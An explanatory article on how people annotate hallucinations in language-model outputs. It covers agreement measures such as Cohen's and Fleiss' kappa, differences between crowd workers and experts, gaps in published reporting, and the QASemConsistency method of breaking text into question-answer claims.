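# Crowdsourced annotation of hallucinations in language-model outputs: reliability, cost and the limits of non-expert judgement

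## What annotators are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

When a language model summarises an article or answers a question from a document, it sometimes writes things the source does not support, which researchers call hallucination. To measure how often this happens and to build programs that detect it, researchers have annotators read the generated text beside its source and mark the unsupported statements. Much of this annotation takes place on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people with no special training do short tasks for small payments. Whether these workers do the job well depends on what counts as an error and what counts as good annotation, and researchers have defined both in many different ways.

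### Two ways for a summary to go wrong

Take an invented news item:

> The Harbour Street library closed on Monday after a burst pipe flooded the ground floor. Staff carried about 400 books to the town hall. The council expects repairs to take six weeks.

And a summary that a model might produce from it:

> A burst pipe has closed the Harbour Street library, which opened in 1911. Staff took about 400 books to the town hall, and repairs should take six months.

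The news item is the reference text that an annotator checks the summary against. "Six months" contradicts it, which researchers call an intrinsic error. The opening date is an addition, or extrinsic error, because nothing in the news item confirms or contradicts the 1911 date. Both are unsupported content, so an annotator following the usual rules should mark both.

The date may well be correct, but it is still unsupported, because the annotator's job is to compare the summary with the news item. Similarly, if the council was too optimistic and the repairs do take six months, the summary's figure is true but still contradicts its source. Researchers usually call support by a given text faithfulness, and truth in the world factuality. Some tasks supply no reference text, such as when a model answers a trivia question from memory. In those tasks the annotator can only judge truth, and a hallucination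 is a false statement.

Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, trace some conflicting judgements of the same summary to content that is "factual but not faithful", and to small differences between definitions that share a name. They compare two definitions of consistency. Under one, annotators check the summary against the article but also watch for untrue information, so they judge truth in the world as well as faithfulness to the article. Under the other, they skip personal and social statements.

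Detailed guidelines help. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a collection in which models answer questions from supplied documents. Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels: Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned, or Supplementary (for remarks that do not bear on the question). In one example from the guidelines, an answer states that the US women's water polo team scored on 3 of 5 extra-player shots, but the supplied article breaks off after "scoring on 3". The right label is Not Mentioned, whether or not the claim is true.

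Another of their examples allows some inference. An article on a company that will "pick, pack, ship" products supports the claim that the company handles fulfilment logistics. It is harder to judge whether the library item supports "The library should reopen within two months". Six weeks of repairs suggests that it does, but the item doesn't say when work starts. Two careful people could disagree here even after reading the item more closely. Some researchers try to reduce such disagreements by first breaking the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that an annotator can check one at a time, or into simple questions with their answers.

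### Why people still do this work

In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). This rate is how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. It involves no reference text.

Language models can also do much of the checking, and researchers increasingly use them for it. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, counted papers on hallucination at major language-technology venues. The share that mentioned human evaluation fell from 64% in 2019 to 44% in 2024, although the number of such papers rose from 23 to 326. Over the same period, the number that mentioned a language-model judge (a model prompted to do the annotator's task) rose from none to 40.

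People still annotate hallucinations largely because developers need human labels to build and test automatic judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a judge that works from a pool of hallucinations marked by people. In medicine, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covers an evaluation of software that summarises patient records across seven hospitals. The evaluators' automatic detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 small statements as hallucinated, and the credibility of that figure depends on a comparison with physicians' judgements of 295 statements.

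An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates how accuracy can be overstated without human labels. They had a language model label TRIVIA+, then tested a close variant of that labeller, which used the same prompt with three worked examples added. The variant was 93% accurate when scored against the machine labels, but 74% accurate against the human labels. The two labellers made many of the same mistakes, so comparing them could not reveal those mistakes.

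### Who the annotators are

The people behind "human evaluation" differ a great deal in how researchers find them, what preparation they get and how they earn their money.

| Kind | Selection | Training | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Open platform, perhaps with a filter on language, country or past approval rate | A page of instructions | Per task |
| Trained crowd worker | Same platforms, after a qualification test | Practice items with feedback | Per task, often at a better rate |
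| Freelancer or vendor employee | Individual hire, or staff of an annotation company | Briefing, then regular review of the work | Usually by the hour |
| Expert | Knowledge of the subject or of the annotation task | Guidelines, with most of the skill acquired elsewhere | Usually the highest rates, or none when researchers label their own data |

The rows overlap. A crowd worker who has passed a test and spent three months on the same project is hard to distinguish from a vendor's employee. University students, who fit none of the rows well, were about as common as crowd workers in the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed.

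"Expert" is the least reliable of these terms. Dai and colleagues point out that in most work on news summaries it refers to people with experience in summarisation or language-processing research, who need no special knowledge of the events in the news. In a hospital it would mean a physician. Chen and colleagues describe their published labels as "expert annotations", but their annotators were 18 fluent English speakers who had two rounds of training with feedback from the researchers. In the table's terms they are trained annotators, and the distinction matters because even after training each of them was right only about 77% of the time.

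Guidelines written for language researchers sort mistakes into types such as "Relation Error" and "Circumstance Error", which helps developers understand why a model fails. Dai and colleagues doubt that these types match what matters to the people who write and read summaries, and want those people more involved. Their argument supports using ordinary readers as annotators when the text is meant for ordinary readers, but it is much weaker for texts such as discharge letters.

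Crowdsourcing appeals mostly because it is fast and cheap. In one project that Dai and colleagues cite, a crowdsourcing platform delivered 7,000 annotations in a day, while three student annotators took about ten days to produce 4,200.

### Agreement, with and without chance

New model outputs have no correct labels to check annotators against, so researchers often begin by asking several people to label the same items independently and measuring how much they agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two annotators who choose between two labels by tossing a coin will agree on about half of the items.

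Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

"Observed" is the percent agreement written as a fraction. "Chance" is the agreement expected if each annotator marked errors at their usual rate but placed the marks at random. Full agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

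The rate at which annotators mark errors matters a lot when measuring their agreement. Suppose two pairs of annotators each label 200 statements, and each pair agrees on 170 of them, or 85%. Each person in pair A marks half of the statements as errors, while each person in pair B marks a tenth.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark an error | 85 | 5 |
| Only one marks an error | 30 | 30 |
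| Neither marks an error | 85 | 165 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17 |

When one member of pair A marks an error, the other agrees 85 times out of 100, compared with 5 times out of 20 in pair B. Nearly all of pair B's 85% agreement comes from statements in which neither person saw an error. If two annotators mark no errors, they agree on 100% of the items, chance agreement is also 100%, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

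Statisticians have long argued over whether this sensitivity to rare labels is a defect of kappa. It seems mostly useful when the goal is to find errors, because pair B's low score reflects a real failure to agree on where the errors are. But readers can't interpret a kappa without knowing how common the errors were.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Each item's score is the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two people say "error" and a third says "fine", one pair out of three agrees, so the item scores 1/3. Observed agreement is the average score over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given. Kappa is then calculated from these two values with the same formula as Cohen's.

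Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Krippendorff's alpha gives almost the same results for the two invented pairs, 0.70 and 0.17. Researchers choose it when different people have labelled different items, which is normal on a crowdsourcing platform, or when some disagreements are worse than others. On a five-point severity scale, for example, a disagreement between 1 and 5 can count for more than one between 4 and 5.

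The threshold for good agreement is a matter of convention. Schmidtová and colleagues treat values up to 0.35 as low, 0.36 to 0.60 as medium and higher values as high. Annotators on TRIVIA+ reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, which is medium on that scale. Chen and colleagues call this fair to good and attribute the score to difficult, ambiguous material.

### Agreeing and being wrong

Suppose the library summary had contained the sentence "The flood ruined about 400 books." Three annotators remember a flood and 400 books, so they all mark the sentence as supported. But in the news item, staff carry the books to the town hall, and there is no mention of any being ruined. The annotators agree perfectly, and all three are wrong. Correcting for chance agreement cannot help, because the familiar details in the sentence make all annotators prone to the same mistake.

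The TRIVIA+ figures allow a rough check on how much this happens. Single annotators were right about 77% of the time, and labels that two of them agreed on were right 89% of the time, so agreement is informative but fallible. If two such annotators made their mistakes independently on a two-way choice, the labels they agreed on would be right about 92% of the time (0.77² divided by 0.77² + 0.23²). With four labels the figure should be higher still, since two annotators who are both wrong must also pick the same wrong label to agree. The observed 89% is somewhat lower, which suggests that the annotators tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

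To measure accuracy, a study needs gold labels, which it treats as correct. These may come from experts, from a majority vote (the label that most annotators chose) or from adjudication, a second review of the items on which the first judgements differed. A vote can turn a shared mistake into a gold label. For the first third of TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues started with two annotators per sentence and added two more, then another two, only where people disagreed, so a mistake that the first two shared got no further review. For the remainder, they collected three labels per sample after removing several annotators with the help of the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of everyone's labels. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it can also give a low rating to the one person who notices a subtle error that the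 others miss.

Even with gold labels, accuracy alone is a poor guide when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 200 statements are unsupported, and an annotator marks 25 statements as unsupported, 15 of them correctly. Her recall, the share of real errors that she found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Her precision, the share of her marks that are real errors, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Her accuracy is 92.5%. An annotator who marks nothing would still have an accuracy of 90%, with a recall of zero.

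The same arithmetic applies to the hospital detector. According to Yesil Science, it matched the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 statements, so it differed on nine. If about 12% of those statements were unsupported, as in the larger set, there were about 35 errors to find. If all nine differences were errors it missed, the detector would have overlooked about a quarter of the errors while still agreeing with the physicians on 97% of the statements.

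### What published evaluations leave out

Schmidtová and colleagues screened 12,418 papers from 2019 to 2024, ranked the 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation, and read the top 150 to check their relevance. This left 61 papers containing 64 human evaluations of hallucination. Almost half concerned summaries.

Most of these evaluations judged faithfulness to the source. Seven papers compared outputs with outside knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the annotators compared them with. Five papers did not define hallucination, and the definitions in use often conflicted. One, for medical texts, counted missing information as hallucination. Another covered only wording with no counterpart in the input and excluded failed attempts to convey something that was there, so an annotator following it would mark the library's 1911 but not the six months. A third assigned the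 bad score to anything incorrect and added that "gibberish also gets this". Papers were generally vague about whether a statement had to contradict the source or merely go beyond it.

The gaps in reporting are larger:

- 41 evaluations lacked any account of quality assurance, such as a pilot study or training for annotators.
- 37 did not report what the annotators earned. Some of the rest offered phrases like "above the minimum wage".
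- 18 did not provide guidelines, and only six included examples for annotators to learn from.
- 19 gave no qualifications for the annotators, and a dozen or so did not identify them even as students, crowd workers or experts.

The survey puts the number of papers that report no agreement figure at 27 in its text and 20 in its chart, perhaps because the chart's category also includes other quality measures, such as accuracy. Of the papers that did report agreement, 20 had high scores by the survey's cut-offs, 15 had medium scores and only two had low scores, which seems too few given how hard the task is. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor agreement preferred not to publish it, perhaps for fear of reviewers. They argue that a low score after proper piloting and checks may only reflect ambiguous material. If they are right that low scores go unreported, published figures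 make annotators look more consistent than they are.

Even complete reports are hard to compare, because the scores depend on more than the annotators, including the share of errors in the collection. Chen and colleagues list the proportion of hallucinated answers in several collections, from 29% in the question-answering part of RAGTruth to 50% in that of HaluEval, where a model was asked to produce the errors. If two annotators agreed on 85% of items and marked errors at the collection's own rate, their kappa would be about 0.64 on the RAGTruth answers, 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.28 at the hospital detector's 12%.

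The size of the item being judged also affects how common errors appear to be in the same text. On TRIVIA+, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. If 5% of sentences are unsupported and each answer has eight sentences, about a third of answers will contain an error, assuming that errors fall independently. Other studies use span labelling, in which annotators mark the exact words at fault. One person may underline "six months" and another "repairs should take six months", and whether this counts as agreement depends on the scoring rule. The choice of material can also affect the results. Chen and colleagues picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the known correct answer, in order to collect more hallucinations for the same annotation effort. Scores from such a set might not carry over to a set of mostly sound answers.

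## Breaking a text into simple questions and answers

Before annotation starts, researchers must choose a unit of judgement, which is what annotators label. It can be a whole summary, a sentence, a few words, or a short claim drawn from the text. The choice limits how precisely annotators can locate an error. It can also change a summary's score a great deal, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

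*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a news report about a 25-year-old man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Laboratory tests confirmed that he had measles, but an examination could not establish whether the disease was the main cause of his death. An inquest was due to open on the Tuesday.

A model condensed the report into one sentence, which stated that an inquest into the death of a man "who died of measles" had opened and adjourned after a post-mortem examination "failed to establish how he got ...". That sentence contains three mistakes. The inquest had not opened yet, the cause of death was still unknown, and the examination had failed to find that cause rather than the source of the infection.

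### One sentence, five units

An annotator who rates a whole summary from 1 to 5 might give it a 2. That score ranks the summary below better ones but doesn't show where the mistakes are. Two annotators could also give it a 2 for different reasons, and they would appear to agree perfectly.

Labelling the sentence here is no more informative than labelling the whole summary, because the summary is only one sentence long. In longer texts, sentence labels help locate errors, but many sentences are partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FACTSCORE* (2023) that 40% of sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information.

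The annotators of CLIFF, an earlier collection of summaries, used span labelling. In this summary they marked only "how he got the illness", so they missed the cause of death and the inquest. That phrase is also an odd one to mark, because the man did get the illness. The mistake is in how the summary connects the phrase to the examination, which span labelling can't mark.

Min and colleagues proposed atomic claims instead, each with a single piece of information. Following their instructions, the language model GPT-4o split the measles summary into five:

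- An inquest into the death of a man has been opened. (Unsupported)
- The man died of measles. (Unsupported)
- A post-mortem examination was conducted. (Supported)
- The post-mortem examination failed to establish how he got measles. (Unsupported)
- The inquest has been adjourned. (Unsupported)

One claim in five is supported, which gives a score of 20%. But "The man died of measles" still contains two pieces of information, that he died and what killed him, and the label "unsupported" doesn't show which of them is wrong.

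Cattan and colleagues separate the two by writing each relation as a question with its answer:

| Verb | Question and answer | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| died | Who died? A man | Yes |
| died | How did someone die? From measles | No |
| failed | What failed to do something? A post-mortem examination | Yes |
| failed | What did something fail to do? To establish how he got the illness | No |
| got | Who got something? A man | Yes |
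| got | What did someone get? Measles | Yes |
| opened | What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man | No |
| establish | What didn't establish something? A post-mortem examination | Yes |
| establish | What didn't something establish? How he got the illness | No |

Three more pairs concern the noun "examination", and two of those have support. The total is 7 out of 12, or 58%.

The higher score is not more correct. The five unsupported pairs come from only three mistakes. The examination's wrong purpose appears in three pairs and the wrong cause of death in only one, although most readers would probably care more about the cause of death. The score measures the share of stated relations that the source supports, not how misleading the summary is. It also makes little sense to compare a score based on pairs with one based on atomic claims.

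The better argument for question-answer pairs is that they show where the errors are. In the collection that Cattan and colleagues annotated, 27% of the verbs and event nouns had both supported and unsupported pairs, which a single label per event would not have shown. On average, a sentence broke down into 6.3 pairs, compared with 4.1 atomic claims.

### How the method works

Cattan and colleagues call their method QASemConsistency. It has four steps:

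1. Software finds every verb in the generated text, and every noun that names an event, such as "examination".
2. For each of these, a parser (here a language model trained for this one job) writes a question for every participant or circumstance and takes the answer from the sentence.
3. Annotators compare each pair with the reference text and label it supported or not supported.
4. The score is the number of supported pairs divided by the number of all pairs.

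For "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile", the second step gives seven pairs:

| bought | gave |
|---|---|
| Who bought something? Mary | Who gave something? Mary |
| What did someone buy? A book | What did someone give? A book |
| When did someone buy something? Yesterday | Who gave something to? John |
| | How did someone give? With a smile |

The questions sound stilted because they follow a template. *QASem Parsing* (2022) describes its seven slots, which hold a question word, the verb, any auxiliary verb, a preposition, and placeholders for the subject and two objects. Placeholders such as "someone" and "something" keep other claims out of the question. Some older automatic methods instead built questions from the summary's own wording. For the measles summary, one produced "Who died of measles?" with the answer "A man", which nobody can judge without also judging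 the cause of death.

Annotators do the third step in two passes. They first look at the answers alone and mark any that the reference text neither mentions nor implies. Every pair with a marked answer counts as unsupported without further checking, and these errors are extrinsic. If the summary had reported the death of a woman, for example, annotators would mark "a woman". They then judge the remaining pairs, where any errors are intrinsic. Cattan and colleagues advise them to turn each pair into a statement, such as "Someone opened an investigation", and check whether the reference text supports it.

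Annotators may use common knowledge, but only together with the reference text. For example, an article reporting that boiling water spilled on Max's hand supports the claim that water hotter than 80 degrees Celsius spilled on Max's hand, but not the claim that water boils at 100 degrees, which an annotator would accept without reading the article.

### Where the questions come from

The pairs follow an idea from formal semantics, the study of meaning with the tools of logic. Philosophers and linguists after Donald Davidson treat an event as a thing that one can describe piece by piece. Mary's purchase becomes:

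$$\exists e\,[\text{Buying}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, \text{Mary}) \land \text{Theme}(e, \text{book}) \land \text{Time}(e, \text{yesterday})]$$

In words, there was an event *e*, *e* was a buying, Mary was the buyer, a book was what she bought, and *e* happened yesterday. If Mary bought the book last week, only the last part is false. Each question-answer pair corresponds roughly to one part of the formula.

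Linguists already had notations for such relations, and researchers had used two of them, dependency arcs and meaning graphs, to locate unsupported content. Dependency arcs are labelled arrows between the words of a sentence. Meaning graphs connect concepts with labelled arrows, such as ":poss" for possession. To judge a single arrow, an annotator would have to learn the labels and work out what that arrow means apart from the rest of the sentence. Cattan and colleagues point out that researchers had therefore applied these methods only automatically, with models trained on artificial data.

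He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2015), in *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling*, replaced semantic role labels with ordinary questions. *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations* (2018) describes a collection of more than 100,000 such questions, written by crowd workers with very little training. Getting a complete set is harder. In pilot studies for *QA-Noun* (Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues, 2025), individual crowd workers often missed relations, so for the test data two trained annotators wrote question-answer pairs for each noun separately and then agreed on a single set. In QASemConsistency, crowd workers only judge the pairs, and completeness depends on the parser.

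Splitting the formula also loses the *e* that ties its parts together. Suppose an article reports that Mary bought a book and John bought a lamp, but a summary states that Mary bought the lamp. The article supports "Who bought something? Mary" and, because John bought a lamp, it also supports "What did someone buy? A lamp". Both pairs pass, though the summary is wrong.

Human annotators may well catch this, since they see the whole summary and all the pairs for a verb together. Cattan and colleagues' instructions for language models are more permissive. One example is an article in which Real Madrid beats PSG in the Champions League final. "Who won something? PSG" is unsupported because PSG won nothing, but "What did someone win? The UEFA Champions League" is supported because someone won it. If the article had mentioned another trophy that PSG won, both pairs would have counted as supported.

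### When the parser is wrong

Cattan and colleagues tested their parser against question-answer pairs written by people. It reached an F1 of 75.9 on verbs and 72.4 on event nouns, where F1 combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100. If precision and recall were equal, about a quarter of the parser's answers would match no human answer, and the parser would miss about a quarter of the human answers. The matching rule was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the words it shared with the human answer made up at least 30% of all the words in the two answers.

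Some of the errors are easy to spot. The parser produced "Where did someone militantise?" from a sentence about a Swedish man kidnapped by "Islamist militants", and "Who was captained?" from the noun "captivity" in the same sentence. Other errors look reasonable. In one summary, police arrested a man on suspicion of murder after another man was found dead at a house in Cambridgeshire. The parser produced "Where was someone arrested? At a house in Cambridgeshire". An annotator who compares this pair with the article may rightly label it unsupported, which lowers the summary's score for a claim that isn't in the summary.

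To prevent this, Cattan and colleagues had an annotator check beforehand that each pair made sense and matched the generated text. This took less than an hour for 500 pairs. However, removing bad pairs does not help when the parser skips a relation, because no annotator judges that relation and an error in it cannot lower the score.

### Adjectives, order and lost context

The question-answer pairs are built around events, so descriptions tend to stay in the same pair as the nouns they describe. Cattan and colleagues give the example of an article in which John needs to repair his red car after an accident, and a generated sentence that says his blue car was damaged. The method produces "What was damaged? John's blue car", which the article doesn't support, although only the colour is wrong. Ideally, one pair would cover the damage and another the colour.

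The measles summary shows the same problem in reverse. Cattan and colleagues label one of its "examination" pairs, "Who was examined? A man who died of measles", as supported, even though the description of the man is false. They judge only whether someone examined him, because another pair covers the cause of death. This is sensible, but annotators need to know when to ignore a false description in an answer and when to reject the pair because of it.

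*QA-Adj* (Pesahov, Klein and Dagan, 2023) extended the question format to adjectives, which could separate the colour from the car. QA-Noun covers nouns with nine question types, such as "Whose album?" and "What is the year of the album?" Tseytlin and colleagues combined QA-Noun with question-answer pairs for verbs and ran the combined method on 1,000 sentences. It produced 7.2 distinct pairs per sentence, of which the sentence supported 4.8. GPT-4o, using the instructions from Min and colleagues, produced 3.2 distinct claims per sentence, of which 3.1 were supported.

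The finer method recovered about 50% more information, but a third of its distinct pairs misrepresented the sentence they came from. Part of the gap may be due to the models, since models much smaller than GPT-4o produced the pairs. The noun parser reached an F1 of only 55.4, and it chose a suitable question for 58.5% of the answers it correctly found. Its output would need a lot of filtering before annotators could work from it.

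Order and cause are harder to recover. "John missed the train and arrived late" suggests that he was late because he missed the train. "John arrived late and missed the train" suggests that he missed the train because he was late. Both sentences give the same question-answer pairs. *QASem Parsing* includes questions about how events relate, and a pair such as "Why did John arrive late? He missed the train" would distinguish the two sentences. But neither sentence contains a word like "because", so a parser would have to infer the cause before it could write the question.

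In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) based a test on this weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, had a language model split each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent, and Amy then leaves him and goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

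Zheng and colleagues then measured how often a checker scored a true summary above an altered one, where guessing would give 50%. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 50.45% when it checked atomic claims and 64.23% when it read the whole text. A checker they built to lower the score for each pair of events in the wrong order reached 65.25%, only slightly better than reading the whole text. The texts were deliberately deceptive and the checkers were programs, so the results are weak evidence of how often people miss such errors in ordinary summaries. Still, annotators who notice a false sequence in QASemConsistency can only record it in a free-text note, which does not affect the score.

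A claim can also lose its meaning when it is taken out of its paragraph. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim that John Smith supports government regulations. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was about something else. In biographies, some claims depend on earlier ones that turn out to be false, such as praise for a film that the person never made. Min and colleagues had annotators label these "irrelevant". Annotators gave this label to 14% of the facts from InstructGPT, one of the models tested, and most of those facts seem to have depended on false claims in this way.

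Context matters most when a checker sees only the claim and has to search for evidence. Annotators in QASemConsistency also see the generated text, so they can tell who a pronoun such as "he" refers to.

### How small should a claim be?

Min and colleagues' score, like the one for pairs, is the share of supported claims. It weights every claim equally and assumes that support is never debatable. It also depends on who splits the text. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared how ChatGPT and human annotators split 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 sentences and fewer for 18. Each extra claim changes the score's denominator, even if judgements about the facts stay the same.

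Splitting a text too finely can produce claims that are not worth checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of dividing "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Question-answer pairs handle the date better, because "When was someone born? In 1998" keeps it attached to a birth. But the other pair, "Who was born? James", is as trivial as "James was born" and would raise the score whenever the reference text mentions James at all.

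Studies disagree on whether splitting a text makes checking more accurate, and most of the evidence concerns programs rather than people. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies reported improvements and others declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes gains that vary with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. For claims about numbers, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made results worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the central point.

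Splitting a claim into parts can make the overall verdict less accurate, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a supported claim has four parts, a checker judges each part correctly 95% of the time, and the claim passes only if all four parts do. If the mistakes are independent, the claim passes about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A checker that judged the undivided claim with 90% accuracy would do better. A score that counts the share of supported parts is less affected, because one wrong judgement changes the result for only one part.

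The effect of splitting a claim also depends on the evidence supplied with each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that, on one collection, splitting raised F1 by about six points when every part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when the same evidence was repeated for every part. On another collection, adding parts without their own evidence lowered F1 by nearly seven points.

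Much recent work tries to keep claims small without losing their context. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize, then uses a rule to replace the "He" that begins the second claim with Einstein's name. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) deals with a harder example, the claim that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. An annotator who sees the figure without the date and the exclusion might compare it with the wrong statistic, but if the claim includes them, one wrong detail makes all of it unsupported. *TriQua* keeps everything together for checking but scores the population figure, the date and the exclusion separately.

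On 157 biographies, the average gap between their score and the human one was 8.2 percentage points with partial credit and 9.2 without it. The human score was also a share of atomic claims, which probably favours a method that counts small parts. On short claims that came with evidence, the same model did slightly better when it judged the claim whole (F1 of 86.2) than when it judged it in parts (85.9). With another model the gap was about four points. Liu and colleagues also noticed that VeriScore, a rival system that restores context by writing fuller claims, sometimes added details that were not in the original text.

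These results don't show what works best for human annotators. A strong language model can check every detail in a sentence, but a person in a hurry may see a familiar name and number and move on. A list of question-answer pairs makes details harder to skip because each one needs its own answer. Cattan and colleagues think this is why their trained crowd workers reached substantial agreement.

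## A crowdsourcing study of question-answer claims

To test whether ordinary people could use this format, Cattan and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label 3,098 question-answer pairs, each making one small claim. Three workers judged each claim, and they agreed with each other more than the annotators of two earlier collections of summaries did. Cattan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the format, because workers judge only one simple statement at a time. But they also trained the workers and had someone remove badly formed claims beforehand, and either step alone could have raised agreement.

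### The texts and the workers

The generated texts came from three existing collections, so other annotators had already judged them in other ways.

| Generated text | Reference text | Texts | Sentences | Claims | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | The news article | 74 | 74 | 693 | 0.72 |
| Biographies | The person's Wikipedia page | 36 | 229 | 1,109 | 0.78 |
| Answers from search engines | The sources cited | 41 | 189 | 1,296 | 0.67 |

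Two older models, BART and PEGASUS, each wrote one-sentence summaries of the same 37 news articles. Models such as ChatGPT and InstructGPT wrote the biographies. The answers come from four search engines that write responses with citations, including Bing Chat, and cover queries ranging from how-to questions to debate topics. The news summaries have the most claims per sentence, about nine, compared with about five in the biographies.

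Cattan and colleagues used slides and worked examples to train crowd workers as annotators, then gave each worker personal feedback throughout the project. This approach comes from *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* by Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019), in which workers wrote question-answer pairs instead of judging them.

Roit and colleagues began with a trial round open to the whole platform and contacted the people who had done reasonably well. These people read short guidelines and annotated two practice sets of 15 verbs each. After each set, they received an email about their errors and omissions, which software had found by comparing their work with an expert's. Training took about two hours of a worker's time and half an hour of a trainer's. Roit and colleagues kept 11 of the 30 people trained.

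The training seems to have helped. On a sample of 100 verbs, the trained workers' pairs covered 95.5% of the answers in a reference set that three of the researchers compiled. Pairs from an earlier project with untrained workers covered 70.5%, and precision was similar in both projects. However, Roit and colleagues had two trained workers write pairs for each verb independently and a third merge them, whereas in the earlier project one person wrote the questions and others only checked them. Two writers usually find more answers than one, so training may not account for all of the difference in coverage.

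Workers saw the reference text on the left of the screen and the generated text on the right. They checked the answers first and then the claims, one verb at a time, giving each a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They could go back to the first step to change their labels. They could look up an unfamiliar term, such as "six-under-par", but could not search the web for facts missing from the reference text. Cattan and colleagues encouraged workers to write notes justifying their labels, hoping this would make them think harder.

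### How much the workers agreed

All three kappas count as high on the scale that Schmidtová and colleagues use, though the paper gives the figure for the biographies as 0.79 in its text and 0.78 in its table. Agreement was lowest on the answers from search engines, possibly because these often explain or advise, and it is harder to judge whether a web page supports a piece of advice than whether a Wikipedia page supports a date of birth.

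Cattan and colleagues compare their results with two lower figures. One is a kappa of 0.58 for whole sentences, from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* by Pagnoni and colleagues (2021). The other is a kappa of 0.35 for marked words, from *CLIFF* by Cao and Wang (2021), the collection that supplied the news summaries. The studies differ in much more than the size of the unit:

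| | Cattan and colleagues, news summaries | Pagnoni and colleagues | Cao and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Three trained crowd workers per claim | Three trained crowd workers per sentence | Two people with long experience of such work |
| Unit | Question-answer claim | Sentence | Any run of words |
| Choice | Supported or not | Factual or not, then type of error | Intrinsic error, extrinsic error, world knowledge or unmarked |
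| Addition that Wikipedia confirms | Unsupported | Error | Not an error |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.58 for the first choice | 0.35 |

The comparison with Cao and Wang is more striking because their two annotators were experts, in that they had extensive experience of evaluating summaries and labelling errors. It doesn't show that trained crowd workers are more reliable than experts, since Cao and Wang's annotators had to choose the exact words at fault and the kind of error. Two people who noticed the same mistake could still disagree about where it began or what to call it. The annotators also met after every 50 samples to settle their differences, so the final labels are probably better than an agreement of 0.35 suggests. The same two people reached 0.45 on a second set of summaries, from a different news collection.

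Pagnoni and colleagues' results illustrate how much the number of choices affects agreement. Agreement among their workers was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on which of eight types of error it contained. The second figure covers only sentences that all three workers had judged not factual.

The 0.58 itself is a fairer comparison, since it also comes from trained workers on Mechanical Turk making a two-way choice. Those workers had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and Pagnoni and colleagues kept testing them during the project with artificial errors. On average, 91% of the workers sided with the majority. With three workers per sentence, this means one dissented on about 27% of the sentences and any two agreed about 82% of the time. Together with the kappa, these figures imply that workers labelled a little under a third of the sentences as not factual.

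If Cattan and colleagues' workers rejected claims at the same rate, a kappa of 0.72 would mean that any two of them agreed 88% of the time and that one dissented on about 18% of the claims. Agreement between two workers would then be 88%, compared with 82% for sentence labels. This is a real gain, but smaller than a reader might expect after mistaking the two kappas for percentages.

### Were the labels right?

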